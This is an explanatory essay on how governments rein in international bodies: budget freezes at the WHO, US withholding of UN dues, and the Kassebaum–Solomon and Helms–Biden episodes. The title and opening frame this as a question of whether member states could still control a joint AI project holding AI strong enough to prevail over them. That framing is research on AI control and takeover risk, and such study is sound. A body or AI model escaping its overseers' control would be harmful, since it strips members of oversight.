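# How member states have reined in international bodies, and whether the same tools would work on one that held decisive AI

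## How governments control an international body, and how to tell that it has drifted

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty to do work on their behalf, such as lending money, tracking epidemics or inspecting weapons. Member states fund it and vote on what it does, but a permanent staff does the work, and governments have often concluded that they had lost control of the staff. They have responded by freezing budgets, refusing to pay dues, restricting their money to chosen projects, bargaining with votes and capital, threatening to leave, and leaving. These attempts are relevant to the newer idea of a joint AI project, an international body that would build or hold the most advanced AI for its members. Such a body might gain decisive AI capability, meaning AI strong enough for its holder to prevail over any member state that opposed it. Its members would then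 need to know which of these methods of control still worked.

### The parts of an international body

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, has the usual structure. Representatives of all the member states propose schemes and vote on them in its governing body, the Health Assembly. The Assembly can ask the director-general, the WHO's executive head, for detailed plans. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes how the finished plans go before the Assembly and then to the permanent staff, who carry them out. The staff and the director-general make up the secretariat. Many international bodies also have a smaller board of member states that meets between the full assemblies.

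On paper, the members instruct the staff, but "the WHO" can mean either a vote of its members or an act of its employees, which causes much confusion. *Multilateral Development Banks as Agents of Connectivity* describes the underlying paradox that states create an organization as their agent, yet are also part of it through its assembly. The secretariat does not always act as a single body either. Earlier research that Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2022) cite in *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* found that WHO headquarters in Geneva did not control its regional and country offices.

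Voting rules decide which members can give the staff an order, so the same government can have far more power in one body than in another. Tierney (2008) compares several of these rules in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*. In the WHO's assembly, each state has one vote, and a simple majority can issue instructions. At the World Bank, votes follow shareholdings, so as few as eight of the 181 states then represented on its board could form a majority. NATO's council needs unanimity. Amending the founding articles of the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, the only member with more than 15 percent, can block an amendment alone.

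International bodies have two main sources of money. Assessed contributions are dues that each member must pay on an agreed scale. They fund the regular budget, which the governing body votes on. Voluntary contributions, also called extrabudgetary funds, are what members and others choose to give in addition. A member's only formal say over how its dues are spent is its vote, but a donor can attach conditions to a voluntary contribution. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy*, which reviews proposals for funding the WHO, links the rising share of extrabudgetary money, together with low funding from member states, to a loss of autonomy and of the capacity to lead.

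### Why governments delegate, and what they cannot see

Political scientists usually analyse these arrangements with principal-agent theory, which they took from economics and the study of domestic politics. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard version for international bodies. A principal grants authority to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal can revoke it. Tierney classes a grant that nobody can revoke as abdication rather than delegation. By that definition, member states would have abdicated to a body they could no longer overrule.

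States delegate because an agent brings expertise, time and resources, helps them reach decisions, makes their promises to one another more credible, and can lock in a policy they favour (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering cooperation*). Using data from the United Nations Treaty Series, Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found some delegation in almost half of all international agreements. States delegated to outside bodies more often when the parties were numerous and varied or the problem was complex.

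The theory calls this problem agency slack, meaning independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. It can take the form of shirking, where the agent puts in less effort than it should, or slippage, where the agent shifts policy away from what the principal wants and towards what it prefers itself. In this section, "drift" covers both and means that a secretariat acts in ways its members did not authorise and would not choose.

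Members can screen the people they hire, monitor what they do and punish them for disobedience. All of this takes money and attention, which Hawkins and colleagues count as a loss in addition to whatever the body does wrong. A government that checked every decision would save little by delegating, so it checks some and trusts the staff with the rest. The more technical the work, the more goes unchecked, because the staff know things that the assembly's delegates do not.

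Secretariats can overstep their authority without doing so routinely. In 2003, during the SARS epidemic, the WHO directly warned travellers away from countries with large outbreaks, which it had never done before. Cortell and Peterson (2006), in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, treat the warnings as a real case of staff going beyond their contract with the members, but an exception, since WHO staff had mostly avoided such steps before and avoided them afterwards. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, compared eight major bodies and found that some secretariats stayed obedient under weak control while others overstepped despite strong control. They argue that secretariats differ in how hard they try to get round members' controls.

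Disagreement among members gives the staff more freedom than secrecy does. Suppose three members want a programme to cost 20, 50 and 80 million dollars. If changing the budget requires unanimity, the staff can choose any sum between 20 and 80 million without being overruled, because every change would make at least one member worse off. They could spend 75 million, for example, and the member that wants 80 would block any cut. If a simple majority is enough, only 50 million would survive a vote, since two of the three members would vote to move any other figure towards it. The staff therefore have more freedom when members' preferences are further apart and when a new instruction needs more votes.

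The United Nations inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion. In April 1991 the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let the inspectors choose additional sites to search. UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit over the objections of the United States, and in 1995 it added a unit to uncover Iraqi concealment over Russia's objections. As Tierney explains, neither government could undo the unit it opposed, because a new instruction needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, UNSCOM cited its mandate and carried on.

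Tierney calls the Council a collective principal, meaning that its member states share a single contract with the agent, which only the group can change. Some agents have multiple principals that can each act alone, as Congress and the President can towards a US federal agency. Most international bodies answer to a collective principal, so a single government can lobby, complain and threaten, but it cannot give the staff an order.

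Staff can also seek protectors. Drawing on 67 interviews about three bodies, Dijkstra and colleagues report that NATO officials publicly used Donald Trump's first-term complaints to get other allies to spend more on defence, while quietly shielding the alliance from his position on Russia. World Trade Organization officials lacked the leadership and structure for such a strategy, and did little to save their appeals court from paralysis.

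### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a firm's decline by buying elsewhere (exit) or complaining to management (voice). *Exit, Brexit, Voice And Loyalty* (Hilmarsson, 2017) applies these ideas to states and suggests that they may also fit international organizations. For a member state, voice includes voting, making speeches and negotiating over the budget, and exit means giving up membership. Some tools fall between the two. A government that stops paying its dues but keeps its seat is still using voice, but it also deprives the body of money, as exit would.

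The threat of exit can strengthen a member's voice, but a member that has left can no longer vote. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) describes withdrawal as often a last-ditch attempt to negotiate change after strategies inside the body have failed, so many departures look like another way of exercising voice. Governments frequently threaten to leave and then stay. Smekal and Tsereteli studied governments that did this with the European Court of Human Rights, and suggest they stayed because they had enough voice to get some of what they wanted, they retained some loyalty to the court, and leaving would have had serious consequences for them.

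Treaty drafters seem to have treated vetoes and exit clauses as partial substitutes, since a state that can block decisions it dislikes has less need of a right to leave. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, 41 percent of founding treaties that require unanimity contain an exit clause, compared with 57 percent of those that use majority voting with one vote per state and 77 percent of those that weight votes.

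### Drift or majority disagreement?

A government that wants to rein in an international body first has to work out whether the secretariat is acting on its own, which is drift, or doing what most members want while a powerful minority objects, which is majority disagreement. Governments often get this wrong, and the minority will usually call majority disagreement drift. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, the authority that states hand to international staff, from pooling, the authority that states give up to one another when they accept collective decisions without a national veto. Drift is a risk of delegation, while majority disagreement is a risk of pooling and would remain even if the staff were perfectly obedient.

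A rough test, then, is whether a policy that a government objects to would end if the whole secretariat were replaced with people who did exactly what the governing body has voted for. If it would, the problem is drift; otherwise, the government's disagreement is with the other members.

The Iraq inspections failed this test. In late 2002 and early 2003, Washington wanted UNSCOM's successor and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, to report that Iraq was in material breach of the Council's resolutions. They did not, and critics called the inspectors incompetent, biased or corrupt. Tierney answers that the inspectors worked for the Council, which had given them no such instruction. The American-led search after the invasion spent more in one year than the inspectors had in twelve and found no banned weapons. Hawkins and colleagues, Tierney among them,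 had earlier written that constant pressure from the United States and other Council members left the inspectors little autonomy. Tierney's later case study is more persuasive, because the pressure did not produce the findings Washington wanted. The one real case of drift came in the 1990s, when American intelligence officers travelled with UNSCOM's teams and planted listening devices, which took the commission outside its mandate. This benefited a member state, so drift does not always mean that staff are pursuing their own aims.

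Board records are the best place to start, because they show whether a resolution authorised the disputed act, who proposed it, and whether the governing body told the staff to stop. Votes show how isolated the complaining state was. If it lost by a wide margin on the policy it says is out of control, the case for drift is weak. Silence from the governing body is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a deadlock rather than approval or disapproval. UNSCOM's special units, for example, remained in place because the members were deadlocked.

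Audits find problems that votes miss, such as spending outside the budget, ignored hiring rules, and a board that received too little information to govern. They are less useful on political questions, because an auditor can establish that a programme lacked clear objectives but not whether the members wanted it. Majority decisions can also be partly the secretariat's own work. According to the Heritage Foundation's *GAO's UNESCO Report Card: A Failing Grade* (1984), an American government audit of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, described an assembly that let the secretariat draft many of its resolutions, while the director-general insisted that he was only carrying out the members' wishes.

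A common shortcut is to infer drift from members' anger. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, checked sixteen UN bodies for four reactions by members: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. Bodies that faced three or more got the top score for slack. Staffing rules that favour the secretariat were close to a necessary condition for a high score, which is useful to anyone designing a new body. But members also cut budgets for other reasons, a flaw in the measure that Heldt and colleagues partly concede. One sign they counted against UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, was a fall in extrabudgetary contributions from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, a period that included a global financial crisis. Inferring drift from a powerful member's reaction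 also assumes that the member is right. The study even gives UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011 as an example of slack, although member states made that decision and the United States opposed it.

Which tool can work depends on whether the secretariat has drifted or is doing what the majority wants. If it has drifted, most members have a reason to correct it once they find out, and ordinary powers such as an audit, a clearer mandate, a tighter budget or a new executive head may be enough. If the majority wants the policy, the staff cannot satisfy the complaining state without disobeying the majority. The state then has to put pressure on the other members, who must decide whether the policy is worth losing its money or membership. A state that only wants its own projects done can bypass the vote by earmarking its contributions. Leaving frees a state from the policy but also removes its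 vote, which strengthens the majority it opposed.

Countries probably leave more often because they disagree with the majority of members than because the secretariat has escaped control. United Nations University finds that countries that withdraw have often come to want different things from the rest of the membership. A secretariat that had escaped control ought to annoy members with moderate positions as well.

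### The tools, and how to judge them

Governments have six main tools, running roughly from mild to severe.

| Tool | What members do | What the body loses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the budget | Vote for a regular budget that does not grow, or that grows only with prices | Room for new programmes and, if inflation goes uncovered, real spending |
| Withholding dues | Refuse to pay assessed contributions they owe, leaving arrears | Cash, and the ability to plan on it |
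| Earmarking | Give voluntary money only for a purpose, place or project they name | The power to set its own priorities |
| Votes and capital at the IMF and World Bank | Use weighted votes on loans and policies, or attach conditions to new capital | Freedom over particular loans, and growth in lending |
| Threatening to leave | Announce that they will go unless the body changes | Confidence in future income and standing |
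| Leaving | Give formal notice and depart when the notice period ends, usually after six months to a year | The member's money, expertise and political backing |

Each IMF member has a quota, a capital share that largely determines its votes and its access to loans. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries depends on donors, who refill it in periodic rounds called replenishments.

The ranking is loose, because withholding breaks a legal obligation and earmarking does not, yet decades of earmarking can reshape a body more than one missed payment. The tools also differ in how many governments they need. A budget freeze needs a coalition large enough to win the vote, while a single state can withhold, earmark or threaten. Withdrawal is also mostly unilateral, according to Good Authority's *Good to know: exiting an international organization*.

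The main signs that a tool worked are changes in the body's spending, its programme, and its management or leadership. Budget figures are easy to find but can mislead, because a cut in the regular budget may only shift an activity to voluntary funding. A change in the programme, meaning that the body stopped, started or redirected the disputed work, is usually closer to the original complaint. Changes in management or leadership include new rules on hiring and auditing and the departure of the executive head. A government can secure these and still fail to change the programme, particularly if the majority supported the programme all along.

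The last question is whether the change lasted and whether the tool caused it. A reform achieves very little if the body drops it once governments restore funding. Cause is harder to establish, because governments tend to apply pressure when a body is already in trouble, and a body in trouble may reform anyway. It helps to know whether the change came after the pressure, whether officials had already planned it, and whether similar bodies that faced no pressure changed in the same years.

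## Freezing the budget: zero real growth and zero nominal growth

A budget freeze, the mildest of the six tools, comes in two versions. Under zero real growth, the regular budget rises only enough to cover inflation and exchange-rate changes. Under zero nominal growth, it stays at the same amount, so inflation reduces its value. The governments that pay most of the dues spread zero real growth across the UN agencies in the 1980s. Some agencies, including the WHO and UNESCO, later moved to zero nominal growth. UNESCO's members froze its budget at $544 million.

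### How the main contributors got their way

The main contributors coordinate through the Geneva Group, an informal caucus they set up in 1964 to influence budgets and management in UN specialized agencies such as the WHO, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In the 1990s the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 14 members in the group.

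From 1981 the United States pressed the agencies to accept no net growth in their programmes, so that anything new would have to replace something old, and to absorb much of the rise in their costs. GAO's *U.S. Participation in U.N. Program Budgets* (1984) found that this campaign helped slow programme growth in most agencies' budgets for 1984–85. Other governments made similar demands. In a 1985 budget debate at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Belgium asked for zero growth in the overall budget, while the United States asked for zero real growth and "maximum absorption" of inflation. Taylor's *The United Nations system under stress* (1991) attributes the financial squeeze of those years to the main contributors' zero-growth policy and American withholding of contributions. Governments were still insisting on zero real growth in March 1991, according to the UN Chief Executives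 Board's *Jointly financed activities*.

The Geneva Group did not have the votes to impose any of this. GAO's *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983) reports how fast the budgets of nine bodies were growing and how the United States had voted on them. Five of the nine appear here.

| Body and budget period | Total increase | Programme growth | US vote |
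|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1982–83 | 14.7% | 0.0% | No |
| FAO, 1982–83 | 30.4% | 5.8% | No |
| UNESCO, 1981–83 | 28.0% | 6.0% | No |
| ILO, 1982–83 | 9.5% | 4.7% | Abstained |
| WHO, 1982–83 | 10.0% | 2.25% | Yes |

The United States voted against three of these budgets and lost each time. GAO warned that developing countries that favoured larger programmes could outvote the Group even if all its members voted no.

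The Group's strength came from who paid for the UN. In the 1980s six countries supplied over 65 percent of its budget, while the more than 100 developing countries in the Group of 77, which held the majority of votes, supplied less than 9 percent. These figures come from *The United Nations Is Not Exempt from Budget Belt Tightening*, a Heritage Foundation paper arguing for American cuts. The majority had little reason to economize because it would pay only a small share of any increase, but it could not pay for a larger programme by itself.

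The Geneva Group did most of its work before the vote. Its members agreed a common position and pressed it while the secretariat was still drafting the programme and budget. GAO considered this the main way the United States could influence spending. An executive head needs the big contributors' money as well as the assembly's approval, and so has good reason to propose a figure those contributors will accept. The ceiling may therefore already be in the draft when delegates meet. The General Assembly adopted the UN's own budget for 1996–97 without a vote, although it was $24 million below the previous one and, according to *Tough growth budget*, required the Secretary-General to find another $104 million in savings.

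Voting rules can help too. The size of the WHO's budget needs a two-thirds vote, so 64 of 190 members could block an increase if every member voted. The Group could not reach that number alone, but it had potential allies among poorer members, because a freeze kept their dues down as well. The draft budget resolution of May 1999, printed in the WHO's *Third report of Committee A* (1999), cites the difficulty some members had in paying more.

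All this depends on the contributors staying united. In 1981 the United States began paying its dues late, partly to push for smaller budgets, without consulting the rest of the Group. Some members complained that this made a mockery of consultation. GAO found no evidence that late payment had restrained budgets, and judged the damage to the Group to be its most serious consequence.

### The arithmetic of the two rules

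Under zero real growth, the next budget equals the current one adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. For 2000–01, the WHO secretariat started from the previous budget of $842,654,000. It planned to adjust that figure for expected inflation at headquarters and in the six regions, and for movements between the dollar, the Swiss franc and five regional currencies. The adjusted budget would become the starting point for the following budget.

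The currency adjustment matters a great deal to a body that budgets in dollars and pays salaries in Geneva. If the dollar falls 11 percent against the Swiss franc, as it did over the decade before 1999, the same payroll costs about 12 percent more in dollars. When the dollar strengthens, the adjustment is negative and the budget can fall without cuts to staff or programmes.

Zero nominal growth leaves out both adjustments. If inflation runs at a steady rate *i*, purchasing power after *n* years is 1/(1 + *i*)^*n* of what it was. After ten years, about 82 percent remains at 2 percent inflation, 74 percent at 3 percent, and 61 percent at 5 percent. The size of the cut therefore depends on prices and exchange rates, and governments do not choose it when they vote for a nominal freeze.

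The loss also remains after the freeze ends. If a body returns to zero real growth after ten years of zero nominal growth at 3 percent inflation, its budget stays at 74 percent of its original real value. It would need a one-time rise of 34 percent to recover.

### The WHO's regular budget from 1980 to 2005

The WHO's Assembly voted in 1980 to freeze dues in real terms, starting with the 1982–83 budget, according to Global Health Watch's *Money Talks at the World Health Organization* (2017), a critical history by health campaigners. The freeze was loose at first, since the budget for those two years still included 2.25 percent programme growth. It later became stricter than a freeze in real terms.

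Between 1988–89 and 1998–99, WHO's regular budget rose 38 percent, from $609 million to $843 million. Yet WHO's *Impact of zero real growth* (1999) reports that over those twelve years the organization lost 21 percent of its purchasing power compared with true zero real growth. The secretariat added up the shortfalls in successive budgets to get this figure. In 1988–89, for example, the Assembly approved $22 million, or about 4 percent, less than the secretariat needed to keep up with costs.

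The budget rose in nominal terms but shrank in real terms because costs rose faster. By the secretariat's figures, fully compensating for those costs would have required an increase of over $400 million, to more than $1 billion by 1998–99, but the Assembly allowed an increase of only $234 million. Over roughly the same period, the WHO cut the posts in its established offices by 9 percent, from 2,889 to 2,617, and headquarters lost 23 percent of its posts.

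The 21 percent figure is probably somewhat high, because the secretariat measured the shortfall against its own projections of need, in a paper prepared while it was asking for more money. The same paper gives simpler indicators for the preceding decade: the budget rose 29 percent, staff costs rose 31 percent and the dollar fell 11 percent against the franc. Together these imply a loss of about 12 percent for spending in Geneva. That is still a substantial cut, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The Assembly had been covering only part of the cost increases, much as the United States had asked.

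A government's dues could still rise steeply during a real freeze. Britain's contribution to the WHO's regular budget tripled during one, from £4.3 million in 1981 to £8.4 million in 1991 and £13.4 million in 1994, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament. Inflation, exchange rates and changes in Britain's assessed share could all have contributed, but a finance ministry would have seen only the higher bill, which may be why a nominal freeze appealed to contributors.

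The WHO's budget still rose in nominal terms after 1993, the year to which most accounts, including Global Health Watch and *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy*, date its move to zero nominal growth. In May 1993 the Assembly approved $822.1 million for 1994–95, according to the United Nations' *World Health Organization (WHO)*. The 1996–97 budget was about $842.7 million, or 2.5 percent more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Health Organization*.

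| Budget period | WHO regular budget (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 822.1 |
| 1996–97 | 842.7 |
| 1998–99 | 842.7 |
| 2000–01 | 842.7 |
| 2002–03 | 842.7, plus 13.0 from miscellaneous income |
| 2004–05 | 880.1 |

The Assembly first repeated the previous budget's sum in the 1998–99 budget, which it approved in May 1997. The WHO's Executive Board had not been able to agree beforehand. Some members wanted a 2 percent rise and others no change, according to The Pharma Letter's *World Health Assembly agenda is set*. If the Assembly did endorse zero nominal growth in 1993, it did not apply it for another four years.

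The secretariat did not treat the change as permanent either. In January 1999 the new director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked the Board to return to zero real growth. In WHO's *Director-General's introduction to the proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999), she said that zero nominal growth "has nothing to do with zero. It is all about minus." The members held the budget at $842,654,000 anyway, and did so again in 2001. The amount did not change until the 2004–05 budget, set out in WHO's *Appropriation resolution for the financial period 2004-2005* (2003). At 2 percent annual inflation, the last of the four identical budgets would have bought about 11 percent less than the first.

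### What the secretariat did in response

Dues pay mainly for staff. In 2018–19, for example, the WHO spent 73 percent of its assessed contributions on staff, according to its *Sustainable financing* (2021). Agencies in the UN's common pay system must also apply salary adjustments that outside bodies set, so they cannot save much by holding down pay. When their budgets fall behind costs, the obvious remedy is to cut posts.

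The other remedy was to find money that the freeze did not cover. Brundtland told the Board that the WHO could attract "a larger share of the voluntary cake." In its *Appropriation resolution for the financial period 2002-2003* (2001), the Assembly approved a flat regular budget and noted that the secretariat expected $1.38 billion from other sources. Dues supplied 46 percent of the WHO's budget in 1990–91 and 16 percent in 2020–21. The freeze meant that almost any growth had to come from voluntary contributions, but it does not explain the whole shift, because donors had their own reasons for giving.

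As a result, WHO reports, its units raised funds independently and accepted grants to cover salaries, even when the grants did not quite match the organization's priorities. Because the money was short-term, managers relied on consultants and temporary staff, and recruitment was slow.

It also weakened the governing bodies' oversight. Before 1999, budget documents listed only the voluntary money that the secretariat already knew about, which was always less than what eventually arrived. As a result, Brundtland said, the governing bodies hardly discussed voluntary money, even as it outgrew the part of the budget that members controlled and had strictly limited.

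### Forced priorities or thinner spreading?

The Geneva Group wanted agencies to spend less, but also to drop low-priority work, rank what remained and evaluate it properly. A fixed budget should encourage this, since a new programme then has to displace an old one.

There is some evidence that it did. In 1998 Brundtland ordered a "sunset review", in which each department had to look for activities it could end. The departments identified activities worth more than 10 percent of existing regular-budget allocations, mostly in management, and the secretariat moved about $20 million from general management to technical work and countries. The 1999 resolution then called for further efficiency savings of 2 to 3 percent, roughly $17 million to $25 million, to be spent on high-priority programmes. The WHO probably would not have looked so carefully if its dues had been growing comfortably.

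But the timing does not fit this argument well. Brundtland found that the WHO had automatically carried forward existing allocations "for all too long." By then its budget had been frozen in real or nominal terms for about sixteen years. A shortage of money had not been enough to make it set priorities, and the review came only after a new executive head insisted on one. Not all the savings went to new priorities, either. In 2001 the Assembly asked the secretariat to use them to cover $16.2 million in cost increases and currency changes, although members had earlier intended them for programmes.

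Regional politics also favours equal cuts. If the total is fixed, every increase for one region is a visible loss for another, whose members can vote against it. In 1997, according to Indian Express' *WHO move to cut down on South East Asia budget worries India*, India and other South-East Asian members fought a proposal to cut their region's share and give more to Africa and Central Europe, arguing that their region carried 30 to 40 percent of the world's disease burden. Cutting everybody by the same proportion avoids such a fight. In the mid-1980s WHO officials told GAO that they would respond to a loss of American money by suspending programmes across the board. In 2025, when the WHO faced a much larger loss, all six regions took the same 14 percent cut, though headquarters took nearly a quarter, according to Health Policy Watch's *African nations ask WHO for increased funding*.

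Governments meanwhile kept adding work. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* calls the combination of frozen dues and growing responsibilities a structural defect. The resolutions and decisions that WHO members approved between 2017 and 2020 were estimated to cost $1.08 billion for 2022–23 alone, slightly more than the roughly $1 billion in dues for a two-year budget. The main contributors added work too. While the United States was campaigning for austerity in the early 1980s, it proposed that the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, take on new trade and investment work that would have needed more staff.

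When members do force a body to choose its priorities, it may turn out badly. For 2014–15 they kept the WHO's entire budget, including voluntary money, almost flat at $3.98 billion. Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget* described hard choices and a shift of money away from infectious diseases. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, critics widely faulted the WHO's response. The budget shift may not have caused that failure, but the episode hardly supports forcing such choices.

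A freeze is effective at limiting a secretariat's growth but fairly weak at controlling anything else it does. The American policy of the 1980s did not specify where or how agencies should make reductions, as GAO complained, so the choice fell largely to their staff. The WHO's 1999 resolution let the director-general move up to 10 percent of the money in one budget section to another. A freeze will probably hurt a secretariat that has drifted by hiring too many administrators, but one that is pursuing a policy members never authorized can protect that policy and cut something else.

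### Dues since 2017

The WHO's members have recently begun to raise their dues again. For 2018–19 they agreed to a 3 percent increase, worth $28 million (WHO, *Seventieth World Health Assembly update, 24 May*, 2017). In May 2022 they approved in principle a series of increases that would let dues cover half of the WHO's spending by 2030 (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Member-states Greenlight $6.83b Budget for 2024-25; Countries Demand More Transparency*). Dues then rose by 20 percent for 2024–25, and in May 2025 members approved another 20 percent increase for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025).

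If each increase builds on the last, dues will come to about $1.38 billion for 2026–27, or a third of the $4.2 billion budget. That share has risen partly because the budget has shrunk. After the American decision to leave, the WHO cut its planned $5.3 billion budget by 21 percent, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international bodies. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* reported that the WHO still had a $1.5 billion funding gap when members approved the increase.

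The new dues do not make up for the freeze either. They are about 64 percent higher than the regular budget of 1996–97, but thirty years of inflation at only 2 percent a year would raise prices by 81 percent.

Other UN agencies no longer follow a single rule for cost increases. Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum (2024), in *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system*, found that most include all expected increases in their proposed budgets, while some include only part. The UN refugee agency does not forecast inflation and absorbs it. To limit currency losses, some agencies collect dues in more than one currency, and others, including the WHO, use financial hedges.

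Across the whole UN system, the result has been close to a nominal freeze. Assessed contributions rose by only 4 percent between 2011 and 2023, from $13.3 billion to $13.8 billion. If inflation had been 2 percent a year, they would have bought about 18 percent less in 2023 than in 2011. The pressure has varied across the system, and the UN Secretariat's assessed contributions more than doubled between 2000–01 and 2018–19. But work that started out short of regular funding tends to stay short of it. *Budget Battles at the UN* (2025), by the human rights group ISHR, argues that zero growth holds back the UN's human rights office, which has long relied on donations.

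Since then many agencies have had to plan for outright cuts. Core contributions to the UN's development system, which donors do not tie to particular projects, fell by 27 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026).

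## Withholding dues: the United States and the United Nations budget since 1985

A government that cannot win a budget vote can still withhold its dues. The United States has withheld money from the United Nations on and off since 1980, and on a larger scale since 1985. Its dues make up 22 percent of the regular budget, the largest share of any member, so the UN soon runs short of cash when they go unpaid.

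### How Congress blocks payment, and what it costs

The State Department pays the UN from money that Congress usually appropriates in lump sums covering many bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), this has generally let the executive branch decide how to divide the money, often with little consultation.

Congress can restrict American payments to the UN in several ways. It can deduct the American share of an activity it dislikes. One target in 1985 was the salaries of Soviet staff who passed much of their pay to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Leverage at the U.N.* put the American share at about $18 million a year. Such deductions rarely hurt the activity itself, because dues go into a common pool and the shortfall affects the whole budget. Congress can also cap payments. A 1994 law limits them to 25 percent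 of UN peacekeeping costs, although the UN now bills the United States for just over 26 percent. Congress can also make payment conditional. Its 2026 appropriations act withholds 10 percent of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports that they are taking steps such as protecting whistleblowers and making audits more transparent.

Withholding dues does not cancel the debt. The UN Charter obliges members to pay the organization's expenses in the shares the General Assembly sets, and the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) describes payment as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins. American law lets Congress stop a payment, but the United States is then in breach of a treaty.

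Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can waive this penalty if the member could not help falling behind, as it did for Bolivia and for São Tomé and Príncipe in 2025. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* (2024), members must pay within 30 days of the bill but face no penalty for paying late until they reach the Article 19 limit.

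Because Article 19 ties the debt limit to a member's own dues, the largest contributor can owe the most before losing its vote in the General Assembly. American dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets come to about $2.2 billion a year, so the United States can owe roughly $4.4 billion before it loses that vote. That is more than the UN's regular budget for 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget and could still vote, while Venezuela, the next-largest debtor, owed $38 million and could not. Article 19 does not affect a member's vote or veto in the Security Council.

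### Kassebaum–Solomon and the consensus budget

By the mid-1980s the United States had repeatedly lost budget votes to a majority of member states that paid little of the cost. The secretariat was spending what the Assembly had approved, so the United States disagreed with the majority rather than with a secretariat that had drifted from its mandate.

In 1985 Congress tried to give the UN's larger contributors more say over its budget. An amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon, both Republicans, barred the United States from paying more than 20 percent of the budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies, starting in fiscal year 1987. The cap would stay until those bodies gave members votes in proportion to their contributions on "matters of budgetary consequence", according to the text of the law reprinted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case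 for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*. The American share was then 25 percent, so the cap meant paying one-fifth less.

Neither the secretariat nor the Assembly could grant this demand. The Charter gives each member one vote in the Assembly, and two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must approve and ratify any amendment. Most governments would have had to vote to reduce their own power. The Christian Science Monitor's October 1985 article *Enhancing UN performance* raised this objection and added that America's allies would probably have to cover the shortfall. It also argued that ordinary diplomacy was already working. The United States had joined the Soviet Union and other large contributors in restraining spending, and the current budget was only 1.5 percent above the last one.

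The UN was already short of cash because other members were also behind on their dues. In spring 1986 the Assembly reconvened to deal with the crisis and accepted emergency savings. A group of experts it had appointed then recommended cutting regular-budget posts by 15 percent over three years. The Assembly rejected weighted voting that year, but in December it adopted resolution 41/213, which changed how members prepared the budget.

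Under the resolution, the Secretary-General submits an outline with a proposed total and priorities in the year before the budget itself. A committee of member states examines the outline and tries to agree on it by consensus, meaning no member formally objects. The Assembly's finance committee, the Fifth Committee, then seeks the broadest possible agreement on the full budget. A large contributor on the committee examining the outline could now hold up a total it thought too high before the secretariat had drafted the detailed budget, and developing countries could do the same with a total they thought too low.

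The reform gave the main contributors an informal veto over the budget instead of the weighted votes Kassebaum had asked for. The Assembly kept its formal rule of one vote per member, so the majority could still outvote those contributors if talks failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*, Kassebaum had by then indicated that she would accept a budget committee strongly influenced by the big donors. The threat to withhold dues probably hastened the reform, since the Assembly had resisted any such concession for years. Its effect on spending is harder to establish, because budget growth had slowed before the law took effect.

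The UN changed its procedure without getting a firm American promise to pay in return. When the resolution passed, American officials said they expected Congress to restore the money, but cautioned that the decision lay with a Congress that had not yet convened. From 1986, the United States owed more in arrears than any other member.

### Helms–Biden as a contract

Congress got a quicker result in 1994, when it withheld part of the American dues until the UN created an independent inspector general's office. The General Assembly set one up that year. Doing so took only an ordinary resolution, and Congress could easily check whether the office existed.

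The larger dispute of the 1990s was over peacekeeping. Its cost rose tenfold between 1988 and 1994, and the UN billed the United States for more than 30 percent of it. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New Helms-Biden Agreement to Reform the United Nations* describes how Congress paid only up to its new 25 percent cap and the difference accumulated as arrears. By 1999 the debt was so large that US government auditors warned the country might lose its vote in the General Assembly.

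Late that year Congress passed a law to clear $926 million of the debt in three stages. That included $107 million that the UN owed the United States, which Washington would forgive in exchange for an equal reduction in its arrears. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *US Arrears to the UN* credits the deal to the conservative Republican senator Jesse Helms, the Democratic senator Joseph Biden and Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN.

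| Stage | Sum | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
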